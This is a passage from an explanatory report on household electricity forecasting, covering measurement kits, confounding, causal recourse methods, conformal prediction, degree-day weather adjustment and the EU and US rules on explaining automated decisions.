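Measuring these inputs takes money and effort. *NeedForHeat DataGear* (ter Hofte and van Ravenzwaaij, 2025) describes a measuring kit for Dutch households considering a switch from gas heating. The devices had to cost no more than €250 per home, and ideally no more than €100. The kit couldn't rely on existing smart thermostats because even in 2024 only 31% of homes had one.

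One device records the setpoint by reading the signals between the thermostat and the boiler. Residents have to cut and strip the thermostat wires to install it, guided by an app. Another device measures temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in the living room, and counts the household's phones by Bluetooth to estimate how many people are at home.

Sensors also fail. *Comparative review of hybrid forecasting models for short-term prediction* uses data from 255 Scottish homes with sensors for room temperature, humidity, light and heating pipes. Training and testing required more than a year of uninterrupted readings, which only nine homes had. The candidate inputs did not include room temperature, even though the homes had sensors for it.

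According to the same review, privacy restrictions usually prevent researchers from obtaining details about buildings and their occupants. Occupancy records are sensitive because they also show when a home is empty. Ter Hofte and van Ravenzwaaij reduce the risk by collecting only what the research needs and storing it under pseudonyms. The kit ignores visitors' phones. To match a home with weather data, the app converts the address into a large hexagonal area, with some random error added, and sends only the area to the server.

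An ordinary electricity meter reveals something about people's routines, so leaving out occupancy sensors does not remove the privacy problem. *Data Scarcity in Gas Load Profiling* (2026) estimates occupants' activity from hourly electricity use, without an extra sensor. It fits a formula that includes the weather, then sets the weather terms to zero, so that what remains reflects the use of lights and appliances. The estimate describes only past behaviour.

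Better inputs can improve accuracy as well as advice. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) found that electricity load on a university campus in Colorado had a correlation of 0.470 with occupancy and 0.436 with outdoor temperature. The comparison slightly favours occupancy, because occupancy's relationship with load was linear and temperature's was not. In Crete, the best model of each of the three types in winter and spring included indoor temperature, either separately or as part of the gap. The best neural network used indoor temperature and left out outdoor temperature.

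A controllable input can also make a forecast less certain. The model needs tomorrow's setpoint to forecast tomorrow's load, so the forecast will be wrong if the resident doesn't keep to the planned setpoint. A developer who cared only about accuracy might follow Basri and colleagues, who recommend real-time measurement of electric current as the most valuable investment in sensors. Those measurements would improve the forecast for the next hour but wouldn't add an input the resident could change.

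The easiest way to get a planned setpoint is to have the resident enter it. But the model also has to represent how consumption depends on the setpoint, and it can't learn this from a home where the thermostat has stayed at 21 °C all winter. One solution is to build in some physics. Ter Hofte and van Ravenzwaaij collect their readings for a separate program that combines measurements with equations for heat flow. It estimates how a particular home holds and loses heat, so that an adviser can calculate the effect of better insulation or a different heating system in that home.

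## Whether the predicted saving would happen

A model that includes the thermostat setpoint can calculate how much lowering it reduces the forecast, but the household's saving depends on how much its actual electricity use falls. Models usually learn from ordinary records, which show only which values tend to occur together. The reasons people adjust their thermostats often affect the rest of their electricity use too, so the predicted saving can be far too large or far too small.

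### When people at home turn the heating up

In the earlier heating example, with 18 hours of heating and −1 °C outside, each degree on the thermostat adds 2.25 kWh. Suppose that on days when people are at home, the household sets the thermostat three degrees higher and uses 6 kWh more for cooking, lighting and other things.

| | Setpoint | Heating | Other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day out | 18 °C | 42.75 kWh | 4 kWh | 46.75 kWh |
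| Day at home | 21 °C | 49.5 kWh | 10 kWh | 59.5 kWh |

The totals differ by 12.75 kWh and the setpoints by three degrees. A model without an input for occupancy would therefore estimate that each degree uses 4.25 kWh, but 2 kWh of that comes from the cooking and lighting. Occupancy is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both the setpoint and the consumption. If the family stays at home and lowers the setpoint from 21 °C to 19 °C, the forecast falls by 8.5 kWh but consumption falls by only 4.5 kWh.

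The model's ordinary forecasts can still be accurate. It forecasts 46.75 kWh for a day at 18 °C and 59.5 kWh for a day at 21 °C, and both are right as long as the household keeps its habits, so testing the model on days held back from training would not reveal the error.

Adding occupancy as an input helps only if the records include days when people were home at different setpoints. If the thermostat is always at 21 °C when people are in and at 18 °C when they are out, the data fit any division of the 12.75 kWh between occupancy and setpoint. The office models in Crete had a similar problem when they lacked an input for work hours. Confounding can also hide a saving. If a family turns the thermostat down whenever the oven has been on all afternoon, low setpoints will coincide with high consumption.

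### When past consumption hides the setpoint

Most household models use past consumption, which can make the setpoint look weak. Suppose the household leaves its thermostat alone for weeks at a time. Other influences, such as a visitor or a child at home with a cold, tend to last several days, so that on average four fifths of any unusual consumption recurs the next day. A model with two inputs, yesterday's consumption and today's setpoint, would then learn roughly this formula:

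forecast = 0.8 × yesterday's consumption + 0.45 × today's setpoint + a constant

Yesterday's consumption already includes the effect of yesterday's setpoint, which was nearly always the same as today's, so the formula adds only the remaining fifth of the 2.25 kWh. When someone lowers the thermostat by one degree, the forecast for that day falls by just 0.45 kWh.

If the program uses each forecast as an input to the next, as Kinjo's CET-X does, the predicted saving grows to 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.81 kWh on the second day. The table shows the savings over a week with the setpoint one degree lower.

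| Calculation | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 7 | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past consumption left unchanged | 0.45 kWh | 0.45 kWh | 0.45 kWh | 3.15 kWh |
| Each forecast carried into the next day | 0.45 kWh | 0.81 kWh | 1.78 kWh | 8.64 kWh |
| Actual saving | 2.25 kWh | 2.25 kWh | 2.25 kWh | 15.75 kWh |

Carrying the change forward removes part of the error. To remove the rest, the developer can add yesterday's setpoint as an input. If the records contain enough days on which the setting changed, the model can learn a better formula:

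forecast = 0.8 × yesterday's consumption + 2.25 × today's setpoint − 1.8 × yesterday's setpoint + a constant

This gives the full saving of 2.25 kWh every day, provided that the program carries both the setpoint and the consumption forward. From the second day, yesterday's lower setpoint adds 1.8 kWh to the forecast and yesterday's lower consumption subtracts 1.8 kWh, so the two cancel. A program that updated only yesterday's setpoint would predict a saving of just 0.45 kWh, even with the right formula.

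### Treating a change as an intervention

*Algorithmic Recourse*, by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, offers a general way to handle such side effects by treating a recommended change as an intervention in a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. In its main example, a lender approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short, and an ordinary counterfactual search would recommend raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would be enough, because it would also add $3,000 to the balance.

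Side effects can also cancel a benefit. Moving a rice paddy 100 metres uphill might make it a degree cooler, so a recommendation based only on altitude may not raise the yield.

The household example can show how the calculation works. Laundry dries more slowly in cooler rooms, so suppose that the tumble dryer uses 0.5 × (22 − setpoint) + u kWh a day, where u stands for everything else that affects its use. The calculation has three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction:

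1. Work out u from what happened. At 21 °C the dryer used 1.2 kWh, so u is 0.7 kWh.
2. Replace the setpoint with 19 °C.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the setpoint, keeping u the same. The dryer now uses 2.2 kWh, and the heating 45 kWh instead of 49.5 kWh.

The household saves 3.5 kWh. A search that treated the dryer's use as a separate input and left it unchanged would have predicted a saving of 4.5 kWh.

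The equations also have to match how a person's action changes an input. Setting a thermostat to 19 °C overrides whatever would otherwise have determined the setpoint. But someone who borrows from relatives to raise a bank balance can keep saving from their salary, so the borrowed money adds to the usual balance rather than replacing it.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera compared their method with ordinary counterfactual searches for 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks. The ordinary recommendations required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. But they had estimated the equations from the loan data and treated them as true, so the advantage depends on the equations being right.

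The method requires the complete causal model, including which variables affect which and the exact equations, and there must be no hidden confounders. A household model that omitted occupancy would violate this condition. The paper acknowledges that the true causal model is rarely known, but argues that ordinary counterfactual advice also makes causal assumptions, usually that changing one input leaves the others unchanged.

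Even a good experiment can't establish how much a particular home would save, which the method needs to know. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that when a change affects other inputs, nobody can generally guarantee its result for a particular person without the true equations. Suppose a trial randomly assigns homes to 21 °C or 19 °C. At 21 °C, half the homes use 50 kWh and half use 40 kWh. At 19 °C, half use 46 kWh and half use 36 kWh. Every home might save 4 kWh at the lower setting. But the trial would produce the same figures if lowering the setting cut use from 50 to 36 kWh in half the homes and raised it from 40 to 46 kWh in the rest. The second possibility is far-fetched, but the trial can't exclude it because it never observes the same home on the same day at both settings.

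Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to recommend changes without knowing the exact equations. One averages over many plausible equations and recommends a change only if it is likely to work across them. The other estimates the average effect on similar people. It requires knowing which variables affect which others, but not the form of the equations. In their tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, methods that relied on a single estimated set of equations often recommended changes that failed or were larger than necessary. For households, "homes like yours saved about 4 kWh a day" is therefore easier to justify than "you will save 4.5 kWh".

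### Changing the forecast without changing the consumption

A causal model of the inputs can still produce useless advice if it leaves out the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops would suppress a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction without making the visitor less infectious, whereas vaccination would lower the actual risk.

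Similarly, if a forecast for a home estimated occupancy by counting phones over Bluetooth, as the Dutch measuring kit does, switching off Bluetooth on every phone would lower the forecast but save almost nothing.

König and colleagues therefore include the real outcome in the causal model and look for the cheapest action a that satisfies:

P(the real outcome is good, if the person with inputs x does a) ≥ the chosen confidence

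The search considers only changes to causes of the outcome, because other changes cannot improve it. For a household, a good outcome could be a meter reading below 42 kWh. This version needs even more causal knowledge than the previous one, because it also requires knowing how each input affects real consumption.

In lending, advice that changes only the prediction can also make the model less reliable. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, report that most methods are still designed only to change the prediction. If applicants open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the scores become less informative, the lender retrains the model, and the old advice stops working. The team looks for a model that stays the same after people follow its advice and the lender retrains it, and proves that repeated retraining reaches such a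 model if people's responses are weak enough, under assumptions that include a linear model. A household has less reason to manipulate its forecast, although reporting a false floor area could lower its monthly instalment until the correcting bill arrives.

### Inferring hidden causes from a time series

*Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) introduces CounTS, a neural network that tries to handle unmeasured confounders. CounTS estimates two sets of hidden variables from the input series and the prediction. One set can change over time, as occupancy does, and the other stays constant, as a home's floor area does. To find a counterfactual, CounTS holds both sets at their estimated values and adjusts the input series in small steps until the prediction reaches the target.

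If CounTS correctly inferred from the pattern of use that people were at home, it could compare setpoints with occupancy held fixed, and it would attribute the right 2.25 kWh to each degree. Yan and Wang prove that this sort of calculation gives the true effect of a change, but only if their causal diagram is right and the distribution of the hidden variables is known. In practice, the network has to estimate that distribution, and nothing ensures that the hidden variables it infers represent occupancy.

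The real-world tests of CounTS used night-time breathing recordings from 5,159 people, which the network sorted into sleep stages. The goal in each test was to alter the second of two consecutive 30-second segments so that the network assigned it another stage, such as deep sleep, while leaving the first unchanged. CounTS changed the stage in 88.9% of cases, about as often as the search of Wachter and colleagues (89.5%). On average, it altered the second segment 1.34 times as much as the first. That is better than the best alternative's 1.18 times, but the first segment still changed a good deal.

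Nobody checked whether a person whose breathing changed in this way would have been in deep sleep, and sleepers can't choose how they breathe. None of the tests used energy data. A household version would also have to keep the weather fixed, because CounTS holds only the hidden variables constant and can change any part of the input series.

### Adding a margin for error

*From Explaining to Enabling*, by Fernandes Machado and Huang, deals with another reason why a predicted saving may not happen: the model may have seen too few similar cases. The study concerns insurance, where customers want to know how to lower their premiums. It sets three requirements for a method that recommends changes:

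- **Validity:** the model's prediction after the change meets the target.
- **Actionability:** the change leaves all fixed inputs as they are.
- **Reliability:** the profiles that the method can recommend rarely have actual outcomes above the target.

Meeting the first two requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the third. In the study's simplest example, the true outcome is always 2 and the target is 1, but the model wrongly predicts 0.5 in a region with little data. A search can recommend moving to that region, which meets the first two requirements, but the true outcome would still be 2.

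To enforce reliability, Fernandes Machado and Huang use *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's past errors into a margin around its new predictions. Their version works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data (60% in the study) and set aside another part for calibration (30%).
2. For each calibration case, divide the size of the model's error by the error that is typical for such cases.
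3. Find the value q that 80% of these ratios do not exceed.
4. For a recommended change, calculate an upper bound: the prediction plus q times the typical error for cases like the new one.
5. Accept the recommendation only if the upper bound meets the target.

The typical error is larger where data are sparse, so recommendations that lead to unusual profiles need a bigger margin. The table applies the rule to the heated house, with a target of 42 kWh for heating, q = 1.6 and invented typical errors.

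| Recommendation | Forecast | Typical error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 20 °C | 42.0 kWh | 1.5 kWh | 44.4 kWh | Rejected |
| 15 hours at 20 °C | 39.4 kWh | 1.5 kWh | 41.8 kWh | Accepted |
| 18 hours at 16 °C | 38.3 kWh | 3.0 kWh | 43.1 kWh | Rejected |

The last recommendation has the lowest forecast but fails because the household has hardly ever kept its home at 16 °C.

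### Flood damage

The first test used 57,832 flood insurance claims from Florida. The model predicted the loss ratio, which is the damage divided by the insured value. Three of its eleven inputs counted as controllable: whether the building is elevated, the type of basement, and which floors hold the insured contents. The target was a loss ratio 10% below the current prediction.

One policyholder had a predicted loss ratio of 0.46 and therefore a target of about 0.41.

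| Recommended change | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Move some contents upstairs | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Do both | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Elevate the building and add a finished basement | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Moving contents upstairs lowers the prediction from 0.46 to 0.31, but the new prediction's upper bound is 0.56, which is higher than the original prediction, so the improvement may be a model error. All four recommendations fail the strict test, because the model was so uncertain that no recommendation could pass it. The study instead preferred the recommendations with the lowest upper bounds, which carry no guarantee of a saving.

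By that measure, the best advice in the table includes adding a basement, which seems unlikely to protect a home against floods. Perhaps Florida homes with finished basements differ from others in ways the model doesn't include. Fernandes Machado and Huang question why elevating a building appears to help less than moving its contents, and note that only 14% of the buildings were elevated. Another possible reason is that the data include only damaged buildings, so they leave out any elevated building that stayed dry.

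The study also compared attributions with recommendations for a second policyholder, whose predicted loss ratio was 0.40. Six of the ten highest SHAP scores were for inputs the policyholder could not change, such as the building's age, and the same was true of the ten highest LIME scores. The four SHAP scores for controllable inputs added up to about −0.002, although changing those inputs could lower the prediction to between 0.17 and 0.34.

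### Driving habits

The second test used 98,058 artificial driver records that imitate data from a Canadian insurance programme. The model predicted how many claims a driver would make in a year. Drivers could change their rush-hour driving, extreme acceleration and extreme braking. One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22% and a target of 20%. Avoiding extreme acceleration would lower the prediction to 18%, but its upper bound would be 35%, well above the target. Giving up rush-hour driving and extreme braking would lower the prediction to 10%, with an upper bound of 20%, which just meets the target.

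Such recommendations were rare. Four search methods generated advice for 1,000 drivers, and the table shows how much of it passed.

| Method | How it searches | Passed at 80% confidence | Passed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Copies values one at a time from a similar driver who meets the target | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| WhatIf | Returns the most similar drivers who meet the target | 3.3% | 1.0% |
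| DiCE | Looks for a varied set of changes | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| MOC | Balances several aims, including few and small changes | 0.2% | 0.1% |

MOC recommended the smallest changes and had the fewest reliable recommendations. A recommendation that only just reaches the target can miss it if the prediction is slightly wrong. On average, the recommendations that passed the reliability rule changed 2.7 of the three controllable inputs and lowered the predicted frequency by 61%, compared with 1.4 inputs and 26% without the rule. The reduction is larger partly because the rule favours predictions well below the target.

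### What the guarantee assumes

At 80% confidence, the guarantee is that a randomly drawn case has at most a 20% chance of both passing the test and having an outcome above the target. This does not mean that 80% of accepted recommendations succeed. The corresponding guarantee for accepted cases is:

share that meet the target ≥ 1 − 0.2 / (share of all cases that pass the test)

If half of all cases pass, at least 60% of those will meet the target. If only a fifth pass, the guaranteed share is zero, though the actual share could be much higher.

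New cases must also come from the same population as the calibration data. Last winter's errors may be a poor guide to this winter's if a household has replaced its boiler with a heat pump. A recommended profile isn't a random case either, because the search picks profiles with low predictions, and some of those are too low. Fernandes Machado and Huang therefore describe their rule as a way to screen recommendations, not to certify any particular one.

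Finally, the method assumes that the inputs cause the outcome, which the study did not test. In the confounded household, the model forecasts 46.75 kWh for a day at 18 °C. Suppose the upper bound is 49.75 kWh. Energy use stayed below that on nearly all past days at 18 °C because the family was out. If the family stays at home and lowers the setpoint to 18 °C, it will use 52.75 kWh. The calibration data contain the same confounding as the training data, so a wider margin calculated from them would not reliably solve the problem.

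### Measuring the effect in a home

A comparison group can help separate the effect of an event from that of the weather. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency* compares thermostats in Michigan with those in other states after a request to save energy. As a check, it repeats the comparison for a January cold spell when no request was made. Settings in Michigan rose by only 0.06 °F relative to the other states, so the two groups seem to respond similarly to cold weather. This design measures how a request affects thermostat settings, but a household wants to know how a setting affects its consumption.

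The household could test the predicted saving with a small randomised trial. It would choose two acceptable settings, such as 21 °C and 19 °C, and toss a coin every three days to decide which to use. It would ignore the first day after each toss, because a building takes time to cool down or warm up, and compare the average meter readings for the two settings. The coin toss doesn't depend on who is at home, so days at home and days away would tend to balance across the two settings.

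The trial would need patience. Suppose daily consumption varies with a standard deviation of 6 kWh for reasons other than the setpoint. With n counted days at each setting, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × 6 × √(2/n) kWh

With 28 days at each setting, which takes about twelve weeks, the margin is 3.1 kWh. A measured saving of 4.5 kWh would then be distinguishable from zero, but the true saving could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.6 kWh. If adjusting for weather halved the unexplained variation, six weeks would give a margin of 2.2 kWh. Both margins are slightly too small because they were calculated as if neighbouring days were independent.

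The household should compare days by the setting assigned by the coin toss, including days when someone turned the thermostat up in the evening. Leaving out those days would bring back the confounding, since people probably override the setting more often when they are at home. The result would also include side effects such as extra use of the tumble dryer. It would be an average over the trial's days and weather, so the saving on a particular evening could differ.

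A forecasting model could learn from the same days. Because the setpoint on those days is random, the model's estimate would tend towards the true 2.25 kWh per degree even without occupancy as an input.

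## What the fixed inputs are still good for

The weather can matter even to an energy app user who only wants ways to lower tomorrow's forecast, because the best step can depend on it. Leaving out everything users can't change seems reasonable for such a user, since the explanation would be shorter and the thermostat easier to find, but it would also leave out the weather.

### Weather as a guide to timing

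In the example of the heated house, two fewer hours of heating save 5.5 kWh when it is −1 °C outside but 3.25 kWh at 8 °C. Lowering the setpoint from 21 °C to 19 °C for 18 hours saves 4.5 kWh on either day, because in this simple formula the saving per degree doesn't depend on the weather. The household therefore saves more by shortening the heating on the cold day, but by lowering the setpoint on the mild one. The two steps save the same amount when it is 3 °C outside.

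An app could do this calculation itself and show only the better step, which works if the weather forecast is right. But if the advice includes the forecast, as in "Heat for two hours less tomorrow, because it will be −1 °C", a resident who wakes up to a mild morning knows that the advice may no longer hold.

Solar panels make timing more important. A household with surplus power at noon can run the washing machine on it instead of buying electricity in the evening. If a kilowatt-hour costs 30 cents to buy and earns 8 cents when sold, moving a 1 kWh wash from evening to noon saves 22 cents, because the household gives up the 8 cents it would have earned by selling the power.

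In *That is what we can influence*, Zapico, Menon and Hedin studied nine households with solar panels in a Swedish village in 2023. Each home received a small screen that turned green when there was surplus power and red when the household was buying electricity. The team interviewed residents before the installation and again four months later. Most thought they could move laundry, dishwashing and car charging to sunny hours. Most would not move cooking or showers, although a few started baking or preparing food while the sun was out. Even before the screen arrived, one household turned up the heating when the winter sun shone and turned it down afterwards. Another had set its water heater to run on cheaper night-time electricity in winter and switched it to daytime in spring.

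The screen left out the weather because its colour already showed whether there was power to spare. But it showed only the present moment, and people at work at noon can't respond to it. A forecast of tomorrow's sunshine would let them set a timer the night before. It could also show when the surplus will be too small. In one home with panels of about 9.6 kW, a car drew nearly 11.8 kW while charging, so the household would have had to buy some of it even in full sun. The study relies on what residents said in interviews, so it doesn't show how much consumption they moved to other times.

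Preheating also depends on the weather. Suppose electricity costs 40 cents per kWh from five to eight in the evening and 20 cents in the afternoon. Preheating a home in the afternoon moves 3 kWh of heating out of the expensive hours but uses an extra 0.75 kWh, because a warmer home loses more heat. The household pays €0.75 for 3.75 kWh instead of €1.20 for 3 kWh. On a mild day there is less heating to move. Keeping the home at 21 °C for three hours takes 8.25 kWh when it is −1 °C outside and about 4.9 kWh when it is 8 °C.

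*Evaluating Consumption Effects of Intelligent Control Algorithms for District Heated Buildings* (Solonen, Häkkinen and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial controllers that already reduce the heating when the sun is warming a building. In one group of buildings, sunshine contributed more to the savings in some heating seasons than in others.

### Separating a cold month from other causes

Suppose a household used 848 kWh last January and 1,100 kWh this January. It can't tell whether something is wrong without knowing how the weather differed. The usual measure of that difference is the *degree-day*. A month's total is the sum of the degrees by which each day's average outdoor temperature falls below a base temperature, with warmer days counted as zero. The usual Finnish method, which Solonen and colleagues describe, has a base of 17 °C, so a day with an average of 5 °C adds 12 degree-days.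 Homes are warmer than 17 °C, but people, appliances and sunshine supply the rest of the heat.

Suppose the household's past bills fit this formula:

consumption = 8 kWh × days + 2 kWh × degree-days

The first term covers uses that hardly depend on the weather, such as lighting, cooking and hot water. The second covers heating.

| | Degree-days | Expected consumption | Metered consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
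| Last January | 300 | 248 + 600 = 848 kWh | 848 kWh |
| This January | 400 | 248 + 800 = 1,048 kWh | 1,100 kWh |

This January was about three degrees colder on average, which explains 200 kWh of the increase. The other 52 kWh are unexplained.

A weather adjustment estimates what this January's consumption would have been in last January's weather. The common version multiplies the heating part by the ratio of the degree-days:

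300/400 × (1,100 − 248) + 248 = 887 kWh

This is 39 kWh more than last year instead of 52 kWh, because the formula treats the unexplained consumption as heating and reduces it along with the rest. The 248 kWh for other uses have to be left out of the multiplication, because multiplying the whole meter reading by 300/400 gives 825 kWh, which would look like a saving of 23 kWh.

If an app shows the adjusted figure but leaves out the weather, the household can't connect that figure to its bill, which is for 1,100 kWh.

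The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive (Council of the European Union, 2023) requires a weather correction on some bills for heating, cooling and hot water, including district heating. Bills that reflect actual consumption must compare it in a graph with the same period of the previous year, "climate corrected for heating and cooling". The directive's annex on billing doesn't prescribe a correction method. A 2019 European Commission recommendation (EUR-Lex) links such information to the aim of changing people's behaviour and saving energy.

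The directive also requires a year-on-year comparison on gas bills, but not a correction for the weather. The EU's separate rules for electricity bills also require a comparison and don't mention the weather. A household with electric heating may therefore see only that its consumption rose by 30%, even if most of the increase was due to cold weather.

The residents did not necessarily cause the unexplained 52 kWh. Solonen and colleagues list five kinds of change that affect a building's heat use independently of how its heating is controlled, and only one of them, changes in occupancy and hot water use, is mainly about the residents. The other four are ageing of the building and equipment, changes to the ventilation, changes to the heating system, and large renovations.

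In one of the buildings studied, heat use rose during the 2022–2023 heating season even though the rooms got cooler. Indoor humidity fell at the same time, which suggests that someone had increased the ventilation. Subtracting the effect of the weather and attributing the rest to habits would have meant blaming residents who were already living with lower temperatures.

Some of the 52 kWh may also be ordinary error in the household's formula. Degree-days leave out sunshine and wind, and if the formula is typically off by 40 kWh a month, a gap of 52 kWh is not unusual.

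Later bills can help narrow down the cause. If it is an old freezer in the garage, the extra consumption is about 1.7 kWh a day and will continue in July. If the heating has become less efficient, the extra consumption is 0.13 kWh per degree-day and will disappear in summer.

Degree-day adjustment is unreliable in spring and autumn, when there can be so few degree-days that the ratio becomes unstable. The Finnish method leaves out days above 10 °C in spring and above 12 °C in autumn, but Solonen and colleagues report that this doesn't always solve the problem. They show steadier results from a model of total heat use, including hot water, that also accounts for sunshine.

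They also propose a way to isolate the effect of a new heating controller. They fit one model to roughly the last heating season before the installation and another to the first season after it. They run both models with the weather of later years, using the actual indoor temperatures in the second model, and compare the results. Later changes to the ventilation don't affect the comparison. For the building with increased ventilation, the method showed that cooler rooms had reduced heat use, as expected.

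A household could use a similar calculation to estimate how much a lower setpoint has saved. Comparing total consumption would be better for finding a fault, because the isolated estimate is designed to ignore the changes a fault causes. The method assumes that nothing else important happened in the two seasons used to fit the models. All six researchers work for Danfoss Leanheat, which sells such controllers. They illustrate the method with example buildings but don't test it in an experiment.

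### Reasons that a person can contest

A customer whose energy supplier demands a deposit because of their postcode is unlikely to move to get better terms, but may want to challenge the decision. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out that explanations can expose hidden discrimination in credit scoring and improper use of personal data. They argue that the right explanation depends on the harm it is meant to address. For someone who suspects discrimination, the fixed inputs may matter most, as race did in Wachter and colleagues' predictions of law students' grades.

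Records of fixed inputs can also be wrong. If a supplier has the wrong floor area for a flat, leaving floor area out of the explanation because nobody can change it would make the mistake harder to find.

A company that decides which inputs to mention has a reason to leave out the embarrassing ones. An explanation such as "We will waive the deposit if you pay by direct debit" gives the customer useful advice but doesn't mention the postcode. The company could also choose a convenient baseline for an attribution. If it compares the customer only with others in the same postcode, the postcode gets a score of zero, like the setpoint in the heating example. Anyone checking such an explanation for discrimination needs to know the baseline as well as the scores.

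The risk that people will manipulate a model is a weak argument for hiding its fixed inputs, since people can't change their age to get a better result. They could give a false floor area, but a supplier can check that. A stronger argument is that a list of reasons distracts from advice. A company can solve this by giving the reasons and the advice separately.

Naming an input doesn't show whether its use is unfair. Homes in one postcode may really be older and harder to heat, which would justify a higher forecast but not necessarily a deposit. Removing the postcode from the model may not help either, because other inputs, such as building type, can carry much of the same information.

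### What the law requires

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons or explain how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its relevance won't be clear to the applicant. These duties remain in force, and they can apply to energy companies, because the commentary treats a utility that bills customers after supplying them as a creditor.

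Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Explaining the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result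 might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation that can include changes the customer could not make. The explanation that the law requires could include "You would have passed the check with a different postcode", even though that is useless as advice.

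Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the affected person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

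The systems are those in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring but not household load forecasting. The annex also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 excludes them. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR provides no right to an explanation.

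The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 did not change, but it probably has little practical effect until then. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

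The table applies the three sets of rules to typical cases. Courts might see some of them differently, particularly the monthly instalment.

| Use of an automated system | US credit rules | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app shows tomorrow's load | No | No, because it makes no decision about the person | No |
| A supplier sets a monthly instalment automatically | Probably not | Only if the effect on the customer is serious enough | No |
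| A supplier refuses a customer because of an automated credit score | Yes, if it bills after supply | Probably | From December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems |
| A grid operator uses a forecast as part of a safety system | No | Normally not | Excluded |

Most household forecasts therefore fall outside all three. EU residents can still use the GDPR's general rights to see the personal data a supplier holds about them and to demand corrections.

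### Who is responsible for the consumption

The title of the Swedish study comes from residents who said "that is what we can influence" about their washing machines and dishwashers. Heating and hot water used more electricity in these homes, but one resident said that the heat pump "lives its own life". A list of what these residents felt they could change would cover only a small part of their consumption.

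Zapico and colleagues also describe a criticism of energy tools designed for "Resource Man", an imagined user who studies the data and adjusts his behaviour rationally. Real routines depend on working hours, family life and equipment. If a tool mentions only personal actions, residents may conclude that high consumption is their own fault, even when the main cause is a badly insulated home.

Suppose a tenant lives in the heated house from the earlier example. On a day when it is −1 °C outside, the tenant can save 9.5 kWh by heating for two fewer hours and lowering the setpoint by two degrees. If the landlord added insulation that cut heat loss by 40%, consumption would fall by 19.8 kWh with no loss of comfort. A list of the tenant's options would leave out the insulation, which saves about twice as much.

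Prices can be just as important. Suppose the household whose January consumption rose from 848 to 1,100 kWh also saw its price rise from 25 to 32 cents per kWh. Its bill went up by €140:

| Cause | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | 848 kWh × €0.07 | €59.36 |
| Colder weather | 200 kWh × €0.32 | €64.00 |
| Unexplained | 52 kWh × €0.32 | €16.64 |

The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the new price is applied last, the price accounts for €77, the weather for €50 and the unexplained part for €13. Either way, more than €120 of the increase comes from price and weather. The household may be able to offset some of that by turning down the thermostat, but that doesn't make it responsible for the increase.

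But a tenant who reads that the weather and the landlord are to blame may decide there is no point in doing anything. An explanation can make this less likely by naming who could act on each cause. The tenant can't force the landlord to insulate, but can use the estimate to ask for insulation or to compare flats before the next move.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that research on recourse usually takes a target such as getting a loan as given, without examining whether the person should want it. Ji also warns that disadvantaged people suffer most when a system steers them in the wrong direction. The paper is about major decisions such as choosing a career, but the first point also applies to energy. A program that looks for ways to use 10% less is built on the assumption that using less is desirable. That is the wrong target for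 a household that keeps its rooms at 16 °C because it can't afford more heating. The household may instead need to know that two more degrees for 18 hours would take another 4.5 kWh, or €1.44 a day at the new price, and whether it can get help with the cost.

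## How people respond, and what a household should be told

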